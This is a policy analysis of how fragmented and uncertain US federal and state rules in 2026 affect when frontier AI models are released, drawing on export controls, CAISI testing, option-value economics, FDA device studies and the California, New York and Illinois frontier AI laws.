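# How uncertain and conflicting US rules affect the release of frontier AI models

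## Who has a say in when an AI model is released in the United States

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model normally decides when to release it. No general law requires the company to obtain a licence first or to satisfy a regulator that the model is safe, as a drug maker must before selling a new medicine. This is true even for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The executive order on advanced AI that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (the "June order") did not change this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its frontier-model section must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

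The federal government affected the availability of frontier AI models in 2026. Federal officials used an export-control order to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend Claude Fable 5 for weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages under informal federal pressure. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the federal approach to AI as largely voluntary but also reports that the administration required a company to suspend a model. By October one critic, Conner (2026), was calling the federal arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

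Both descriptions can hold at once because a release has several stages, and different authorities have some hold over each.

### The stages of a release

An AI company first uses a finished model internally. Engineers write code with it, and other staff test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Outsiders usually don't know about the model yet, and the company can delay its release solely because of concerning results in its own tests. The leading example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some of those flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public,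 and the initial decision to withhold it was the company's own.

Outside testing follows or overlaps with internal use. The main federal tester of commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities. Testing can delay a release because it takes time or because it exposes a weakness that the developer wants to fix and retest.

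In a limited preview, the developer lets selected customers or agencies use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos on 7 April 2026 through *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Each decision to expand such a group gives others another chance to object. On 30 April, according to press reports collected in AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the administration told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to admit roughly 70 more organisations. On 2 June the company admitted about 150, roughly twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that this followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The expansion came nearly five weeks after the objection, but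 the dates alone don't show how much of that time was due to the objection.

A model reaches general release when any customer can use it. This step is often delayed for mundane reasons, such as too few chips to serve the expected demand, safeguards that block too much or too little, or an unfinished safety document that a state requires. Even after general release, customers do not always get the same access. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has run a programme with three tiers of access, in which security professionals who qualify get models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Some of a model's abilities can therefore remain, in effect, in limited preview after its general release.

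The last possible stage is withdrawal. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, by choice or under orders. If the government imposed the suspension, the developer can no longer decide alone when customers get the model back. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, no company or agency can recall the copies.

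### Statutes, orders and requests

If officials want to test every frontier model for a month before its public release, the legal form they use determines how firmly the requirement binds a developer.

If Congress passed a statute, or law, requiring the month of testing, every company it covered would have to comply or face whatever penalties Congress set, until Congress repealed the law or a court struck it down. Statutes take a long time to pass and to change, which makes them slow to respond to a fast-moving technology but easier to plan around than any of the alternatives.

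An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal officials. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The president could thus tell federal agencies to prepare to test models, but could compel a company to hand one over only if an existing legal power allowed it. Any later president can revoke an executive order, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if the order used a delegated power.

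Agencies can also use powers granted by statute to issue binding orders to a single company. The important example for AI is the "is-informed letter" of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS uses such a letter to tell one company that particular exports now need a licence. According to the law firm Venable (2024), BIS specifies in the letter which items or activities are covered and how it will treat applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of refusal, and a recipient that goes ahead without the licence breaks the export rules. BIS holds no public rulemaking first, so a letter can arrive without warning. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2023) that a letter can cover items that were not controlled when it arrived, and that a competitor may never receive one. In 2022, BIS sent such letters to chip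 companies before it published a general rule on chip exports to China.

The administration's objection to the wider Mythos preview was, as far as the reports show, only a request, so Anthropic could have ignored it without breaking the law. Companies still have reasons to comply with such requests. The government is a large customer, and officials who make a request may also be able to issue an export letter. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advised developers that staying out of the voluntary review planned in the June order might put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Requests are also hard for outsiders to examine because officials don't have to publish them.

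### Who holds which power

Much of the White House's influence over releases comes from the president's authority to direct how federal departments use their existing powers. The two White House offices that deal most directly with frontier AI are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross. They advise and coordinate, but neither can license or ban a model. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar", another coordinating role (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

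The Commerce Department houses the strongest of the federal bodies involved, BIS, which can stop a transaction with a letter, and one of the weakest, CAISI, which has no power to stop anything. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, but developers sign the testing agreements voluntarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear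 that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and some have yet to do so, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order changed CAISI's name to CAISSI, the longer name on that web page. This report uses CAISI because that was the name during most of the events that follow.

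The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, has the expertise to judge how well a model can break into computers. In his June order, Trump assigned its director to decide which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. Models that cross it become candidates for voluntary review, but the order does not give the NSA power to block their sale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI companies.

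Congress could settle most of this by statute. It could require or forbid testing before release, fund CAISI properly, or displace state law. So far, it has only had proposals to consider. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service pointed to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that deals with transparency and security testing.

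State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their states, even those headquartered elsewhere, unless federal law displaces the state rules. Several states have passed laws on frontier AI, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter those laws. Enforcement usually falls to the state attorney general, who can sue a developer under an AI statute or ordinary consumer-protection law. Such suits tend to come after a release, but a company that expects one may delay the release until its paperwork is complete.

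Courts act only when someone sues. They can decide whether the president had the power to issue an order and how far a delegation from Congress extends. As Richards notes, the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law on how agencies must behave, doesn't allow direct review of the president's acts, but a company can often use it against the agency that carries them out. Export controls are an exception because Congress exempted most decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from APA review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. Lawsuits take time, however, so a developer whose model is off the market may prefer to negotiate even if it has a good claim.

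### Federal policy from 2023 to spring 2026

Federal involvement began in 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. On 30 October that year, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

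Biden's order required those companies to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. They had to include any tests on biological weapons and on finding software vulnerabilities, an ability that would alarm officials in Washington three years later. The order did not require companies to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

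In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty lost its legal basis. In another order that month, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to write a new AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The testing agreements survived because they were voluntary, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised then that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but said the institute would still protect national security.

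Mythos changed this approach. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed the administration on the model. But Dean Ball, who had co-written Trump's AI action plan, told The Hill in April that "the administration was not prepared to deal with this". He said some officials had expected AI progress to level off. Wiley's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that changed the administration's mind about getting involved.

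The government responded piecemeal. The White House objected to the wider Mythos preview on 30 April. On 5 May CAISI, which already had testing agreements with two large developers, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the White House prepared an executive order on frontier models and invited leading AI executives, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

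## Fragmentation, contradiction and uncertainty, and how each can cause delay

By June 2026, a developer with a finished frontier model had to consider several state laws, a federal order whose threshold for review was classified, and a recent White House objection made without a legal order. The term "regulatory uncertainty" here covers at least three different problems, which slow releases in different ways, and solving one may not help with the others.

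### Three problems that often appear together

Regulatory fragmentation means that several authorities set different rules for the same conduct. Contradictory signals are statements or actions by public authorities that a company cannot all rely on at once. Regulatory uncertainty means that a developer cannot predict what authorities will require, which ones will require it, or when. Each can exist without the other two, as some hypothetical cases show.

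Suppose each of the fifty states requires its own safety test before a model's release. Each state publishes its test, its reporting form and a deadline for officials to respond, and keeps to what it has published. These rules are highly fragmented but predictable, and they don't contradict each other, because the developer can run all fifty tests. If the developer can file everywhere at once and the slowest state takes 30 days, the delay is 30 days. If some states will review only models that other states have already passed, the waits add up. The developer may spend a great deal on lawyers and test engineers, but in either case it knows its launch date and can start earlier to allow for the delay.

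Suppose a single national rule requires developers to test their models "adequately". An official writes to a company that its tests are adequate, but the official's superior tells reporters that they are not. These statements contradict each other, but there is no fragmentation because there is only one rule. There is also no uncertainty if everyone knows that the superior has the last word, because the company can then predict that it will have to test again. It loses the time the new tests take, plus any time it wasted by relying on the letter. The contradiction creates uncertainty only if nobody can tell which official will prevail.

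In a last case, one agency applies one rule consistently but keeps the rule secret, and a developer learns that its model is over the limit when the agency calls. There are no conflicting rules or disagreements between officials, but the developer can predict almost nothing. The classified threshold in the June order is somewhat like this, although review under that order is voluntary. The developer cannot build a delay into its schedule because it does not know whether there will be one. It can hold the model back until it hears from the agency, ask the agency in advance, or release the model without knowing whether it is over the limit.

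One problem often leads to another. Fifty fixed state rules are predictable, but each legislature may amend its own, and a federal effort to override state law leaves developers unsure which rules will still apply next year. Distinguishing the problems matters most when someone proposes a remedy. A single national rule would end fragmentation among the states, but it would not help where the problem is one rule with a secret limit. Publishing that limit would end the uncertainty, but if the limit is strict, the delay might be just as long.

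### What a developer may be unable to predict

A developer may be uncertain about what a rule requires, such as which tests to run, what results would be good enough or what evidence officials will accept. It may then test too little and have to start again, or test far more than officials would have asked for.

Uncertainty about who decides can also delay a release. In 2026, a developer that had satisfied CAISI's testers could not be sure that it had also satisfied the NSA or BIS. A cautious developer would seek agreement from every office, which takes as long as the slowest one, and longer if each wants to hear from the others first.

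The June order is an example of uncertainty about timing. Someone who had seen the draft that the White House shelved in May would have known almost exactly what the order would contain, but not when or whether it would take effect. Uncertainty about timing also includes how long officials will take to review a particular model.

The remaining uncertainty is about enforcement, or what happens to a company that goes ahead despite a rule or an official objection. When the administration objected to the wider Mythos preview, Anthropic knew what officials wanted and who wanted it, but did not know whether refusing would have consequences. A developer can face the same uncertainty under a clear statute if it doesn't know whether the state attorney general intends to sue.

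Delaying a model's release makes sense when an answer from regulators is already coming, such as when an agency has promised a decision by Friday. But if officials will explain what they want only after a developer submits something, a developer who waits without submitting anything delays the release and learns nothing.

### Why a company might choose to wait

The standard economic account of such decisions comes from Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983). It considers an investor who can build a project now or wait. It assumes that the investor cannot undo the investment and that new information about the project's returns keeps arriving. Waiting has a cost, such as lost output, but it lets the investor find out whether the project is a mistake before committing to it. Bernanke's rule is to invest only when the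 cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next round of news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

Only the chance of bad news gives an investor a reason to wait, because an investor who has already built the project will benefit fully from any good news. If the best and worst outcomes both become more extreme while the average stays the same, the case for waiting becomes stronger, even though on average the project is as attractive as before. Bernanke showed that this holds even for investors who like risk.

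Bernanke also pointed out that uncertainty does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to diminish soon. A developer may have a very good reason to hold back a model if it expects an agency's decision next week, but it has little reason to hold one back this month because it wonders how the Supreme Court will rule on state AI laws in three years.

The economist Robert Pindyck (1990) illustrates the argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected output is worth $1,100, so building today gives a profit of $300, and under the rule usually taught in business schools the firm should go ahead. But the firm can also wait a year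 and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth $386 today, because the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the loss of a year's revenue would outweigh the protection that waiting gives.

Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. It can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, it might be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck applied the theory to hiring and product development as well as to factories.

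How well the theory fits an AI release depends on how hard the release is to undo. Publishing an open-weight model is about as irreversible as a business decision can be. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but customers will have built products on it, and some will go to a competitor and stay there. A limited preview preserves much of the option, because the developer earns some revenue and learns something about how officials react while it can still change its plans easily.

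### An invented example

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the quantities interact.

A developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or wait T weeks. Waiting costs r per week in lost revenue. If the developer releases now, there is a probability p that the government will force it to withdraw the model, at a loss of L in refunds, broken contracts and departing customers. If the developer waits, it can use the time to find out what officials object to and to fix it, so that the same objection costs only C. Releasing now has an expected cost of pL. Waiting has an expected cost of rT + pC. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice when

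p(L − C) > rT.

This is Bernanke's rule in another form, with the expected size of the mistake on the left and the cost of delay on the right. Suppose r is $20 million a week, T is four weeks, L is $500 million and C is $100 million. Waiting costs $80 million and would save $400 million if there is an objection, so it is worthwhile when p is above 80/400, or 0.2. If the chance of a forced withdrawal is one in ten, the developer should release, because the expected cost is $50 million, compared with $90 million for waiting. If the chance is three in ten, it should wait, because the expected cost is $110 million, compared with $150 million for releasing.

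In that last case, there was a 70% chance that no withdrawal would have come and that the four-week wait was unnecessary. If officials could say on the first day whether they were going to object, the developer would wait only when it had to, saving $56 million on average (0.7 × $80 million). A developer that is certain of an objection (p = 1) also waits four weeks, but the objection causes all of its delay, and even the clearest rule would not shorten it. An outsider who knows only the two release dates cannot tell these delays apart.

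Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a good deal:

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Expected saving if officials object | Waiting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $80 million | $400 million | 0.20 |
| Waiting also loses $60 million of business to a rival | $140 million | $400 million | 0.35 |
| There is only an even chance that four weeks will bring an answer | $80 million | $200 million | 0.40 |
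| A limited preview earns $5 million a week during the wait | $60 million | $400 million | 0.15 |

If there were no chance of an answer within the four weeks, waiting would save nothing and so would never be worthwhile, which is Bernanke's point about uncertainty that will not soon diminish. Selling the preview to selected customers lowers the cost of waiting and makes it more attractive, so a developer that can do this may take longer to reach general release than one that cannot.

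The probability p is the hardest number to estimate. A company can estimate its weekly revenue reasonably well, but a handful of federal interventions is a poor basis for a probability. The developer's own conduct may also change p, since officials may be quicker to act against a company that has ignored a request. Two sensible executives could put p at 0.1 and 0.3 and, with the original figures, make opposite decisions about the same model.

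### When uncertainty brings a release forward

A race with rivals weakens the case for waiting. Pindyck gave the examples of a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one, and a firm whose patent is about to expire. The option to wait is worth less when a firm has less time or when delay costs more. In the invented example, losing $60 million of business to a rival raised the probability of withdrawal above which waiting is better to 0.35. If the rival would take $320 million, that threshold would reach 1, and no probability of withdrawal would make waiting the better choice. A developer in such a race may release early even if it thinks trouble is likely.

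A developer may also want to launch before stricter rules arrive if it expects them to exempt models already on the market, or expects officials to hesitate to withdraw a model that many customers use. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that during the four-week wait the government will adopt a rule that delays unreleased models by a further twelve weeks. At $20 million a week, the extra delay would cost $240 million, or $60 million on average, which raises the threshold to 0.35, just as the rival did. The developer hurries because a stricter rule may come, and it would have more reason to hurry if the rule were certain, since waiting would then cost $320 million and the threshold would be 0.8.

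According to an article in CFO, an influential 1996 paper argued that uncertainty might also spur investment in projects that take years to build. A firm that waits for good news before building may have nothing to sell when the news comes, whereas a firm that has started can usually still stop. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so a developer may do well to keep training while the rules are unclear and decide on release once the model is ready. Unclear release rules could then delay public access to new models without slowing their development much.

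### What economists have measured

The theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and in 1990 Pindyck called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing". *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) is the best-known attempt to close that gap for government policy. Baker, Bloom and Davis set out to capture uncertainty about who will make policy decisions, what they will decide and when, and what economic effects the decisions will have. Model developers face much of the same uncertainty, although this list does not explicitly include enforcement.

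"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" builds a monthly index from articles in ten leading American newspapers that contain a word for the economy, a word for uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation", "Congress" or "White House". It divides each newspaper's count by its total number of articles that month, puts the ten newspapers on a common scale, and sets the average for 1985 to 2009 at 100. To check the method, teams of students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index built from their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's in quarterly data. The index rose around the Gulf Wars, the attacks of 11 September 2001, close presidential elections and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling. But loud political disputes don't necessarily leave businesses unable to plan, and the index barely moved during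 the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996. Newspapers printed more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns, but only about 1% of those articles mentioned both the economy and uncertainty.

Baker and colleagues then compared firms that depend on government purchases to different degrees. Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135%. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, they estimated that a rise of this size is associated with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The corresponding fall in annual employment growth was 4.6 percentage points, more than the average firm's growth rate of 3.4%. Sales showed no statistically significant fall. This roughly fits the theory of waiting, because hiring and building are more costly to reverse than selling existing output.

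The results on finance may be more relevant to AI developers than those on defence contractors. Banks and insurers sell very little directly to the government, but their share prices still became more volatile when newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over financial regulation. Firms in the sector also invested slightly less. So the effect does not seem to depend on the government being a customer.

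For the country as a whole, the economists found that a rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 foreshadowed falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. They cautioned that these results are not necessarily causal. Policy responds to the economy, and newspapers may write about uncertainty when the news is simply bad. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to the analysis, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by about a third. The firm-level comparison is better evidence of a causal effect, but it concerns investment and hiring over months or years. A developer that holds back a finished product for four weeks is making a related decision on a much shorter timescale, so the percentages can't be applied directly to that delay.

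### First and later entrants in medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison to AI releases, because their makers must wait for a decision before they can sell a finished product. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve devices (from 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier version, Stern 2014). Across new categories of device, the first products to enter spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the first ones to follow. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs a company more than 7% of its total spending on bringing a new high-risk device through approval and to market.

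Earlier studies had found the reverse for drugs, where being first was an advantage with the regulator. Stern found that a device's technological novelty was largely unrelated to its time under review, which gives little support to the idea that pioneering devices take longer because reviewers need time to understand strange technology. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy Medical Devices Want Faster FDA Approval* quotes Stern as saying that many of the big delays affected devices that used familiar technology but were in a new product category.

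Unclear procedure seemed to matter much more. For some types of device, the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Stern looked at nine such cases and found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance appeared, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Before that, companies were unsure what data to collect, and the FDA was unsure how to assess the results of different types of study. Reviewers' growing experience with each type of device could also explain some of the improvement.

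Some firms also avoided the burden of going first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. The pioneer pays to work out with the regulator what a good application looks like, and its competitors then use what it learned.

In a passage quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern stresses that drugs, unlike medical devices, are "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them. Frontier AI models resemble devices here, because testers have no long-settled procedure for deciding whether a model's hacking ability is acceptable. The first developer to bring a new ability to officials' attention will probably wait longer than the next one, and written criteria would probably shorten the wait for both.

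Unclear rules could have a larger or smaller effect on AI than on medical devices. A device maker knows that it needs approval, that the FDA will decide and that selling without approval is illegal, so Stern's results mainly concern uncertainty over the content of the rules. An AI developer in 2026 could also be unsure who would decide and what would happen if it went ahead, which might make the effect larger. But a model's new abilities can surprise even the company that trained it, so technical novelty may account for more of the delay than it does with a heart valve, and guidance would do less to reduce that part of the delay. Frontier developers also often replace a leading model within months, so guidance could be out of date by the time several companies had used it.

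Stern also measured only the time that products spent under review. If a company finishes a device but waits for clearer rules before applying, the figures exclude that wait. In AI, where no general law requires an application, such unrecorded waiting could be a large part of the delay.

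## State laws on frontier AI and the federal attempt to override them

State law is the part of the American system that developers can read in advance. California, New York and Illinois have passed broad safety laws for frontier AI that specify thresholds, deadlines and penalties. But President Trump has told federal officials to challenge state AI laws, so developers don't know how long these requirements will last.

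### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The legislature repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's wording, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.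 Descriptions of the RAISE Act written in 2025 are therefore out of date.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which uses the same core template and adds independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
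| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Before operating in the state | Nothing to file | Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs; renewal every two years | Disclosure statement and a fee; renewal every year |
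| Before or at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

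A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the penalties in the last row apply only to large developers.

All three laws address catastrophic risk and define it in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

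The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" more broadly than general release. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that gives a model to CAISI for testing therefore has not deployed it. A limited preview does count as deployment if the customers are there to use the model. The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos to find flaws in their own software, which looks much more like use than evaluation. On that reading, the transparency report is due when the preview opens, perhaps months before general release.

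### Publishing a report and obtaining approval

If a law only requires a developer to publish a document before releasing a model, the developer can post the document and launch the model immediately afterward. A law that requires approval can delay the release, because the model stays off the market if the official responsible does nothing.

None of the three states requires approval before a model is released. The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, but no official has to read it first. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. An employee could write that part in an afternoon. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside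 evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The assessments can take weeks, but the leading developers were already making them before any state required it, and a developer can meet the reporting duty with the system card it already publishes. The law adds delay only if the developer would otherwise have launched before finishing the assessments, which is most likely when a rival is also about to launch.

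A law like California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes it as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives public bodies the means to check. The information can lead to stricter rules later, but it does not stop the model release it came from.

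New York and Illinois come closer to requiring a licence, because they make large developers file disclosure statements. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The bar applies however safe the model is. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a nearly identical one.

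The statements describe the company, though, not the model. They list the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and contacts for officials. A developer can file once, long before it has a model ready, and must file again only at renewal, when ownership of the model changes or when the information changes materially. Neither state requires its regulator to approve the filing. A launch could still be delayed if the regulator had not settled the form or fee by then, since each state lets its regulator set the form and require further information. New York also authorises its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

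The penalty for failing to file is small. New York can charge $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessment, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and the bill text on the Illinois General Assembly's website sets the same daily amount. The hypothetical developer in the previous section lost $20 million a week, or nearly $3 million a day, by waiting. If it considered only money, it would launch without filing and pay the penalty. A real company has other reasons to file first, because both states can still impose their other penalties and regulators will be less patient later with a company that openly breaks a simple rule.

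The safety framework can also delay a release, though less obviously. California already requires each large developer to publish one, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will a year later. In the framework, the developer describes how it measures dangerous abilities, what protections it applies and how it uses the results when deciding whether to deploy. The states do not prescribe these practices, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. If a company has written that it will not release a model until outside testers finish their work, releasing it earlier would therefore be a violation. The company can change that commitment, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The section on voluntary commitments covers how published promises become enforceable.

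The remaining duties have little effect on launch dates. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check once a year whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, but developers do not have to delay a release for the audit. Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong.

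The state laws are therefore poor evidence that fragmentation delays releases. The laws do differ, but a company can deal with most of the differences by following the strictest version of each duty: the 72-hour deadline, the machine-readable summaries and the yearly renewal. It can do these tasks in parallel, like the tests in the earlier example of fifty predictable states. The lawyers and compliance staff cost money, which is a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI, but the revenue threshold spares start-ups most of that cost.

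### Where the text is still unclear

It is unclear when Illinois's transparency report requirement takes effect. The state requires a safety framework "beginning January 1, 2028" and audits from the same date, but the subsection on transparency reports contains no date of its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two waves, with most provisions starting in 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later. The transparency report could belong to either wave, since its subsection is within the section on frameworks. The wording more naturally supports the earlier date, but there is a case for the later one because the report must summarise assessments that the developer made under its framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028.

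The ambiguity in Illinois matters less because a developer launching nationally in 2027 will have to write the report for California and New York anyway. Taking the cautious course in Illinois therefore adds almost no burden.

Deciding which companies SB 53 covers may cause more trouble over time. Ziosi and colleagues list this among California's early choices, along with how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The law tells the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will apply to it. This is an unusually direct instruction to keep a rule predictable, but the recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts on them.

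Lawmakers also anticipated some clashes with federal rules. SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. If a federal agency told a company that its model had crossed the classified threshold in the June order, the company could leave that out of its transparency report and still publish on time. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body or where federal law overrides (preempts) it.

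### A launch in February 2027

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a new frontier model to all customers on 1 February 2027. By then it has filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and paid both states. It has also published a safety framework on its website, as California and New York require. On launch day it posts a system card with the risk summaries in machine-readable form, which serves as its transparency report in every state that requires one. If it had released the model in December 2026, only California's rules would have applied.

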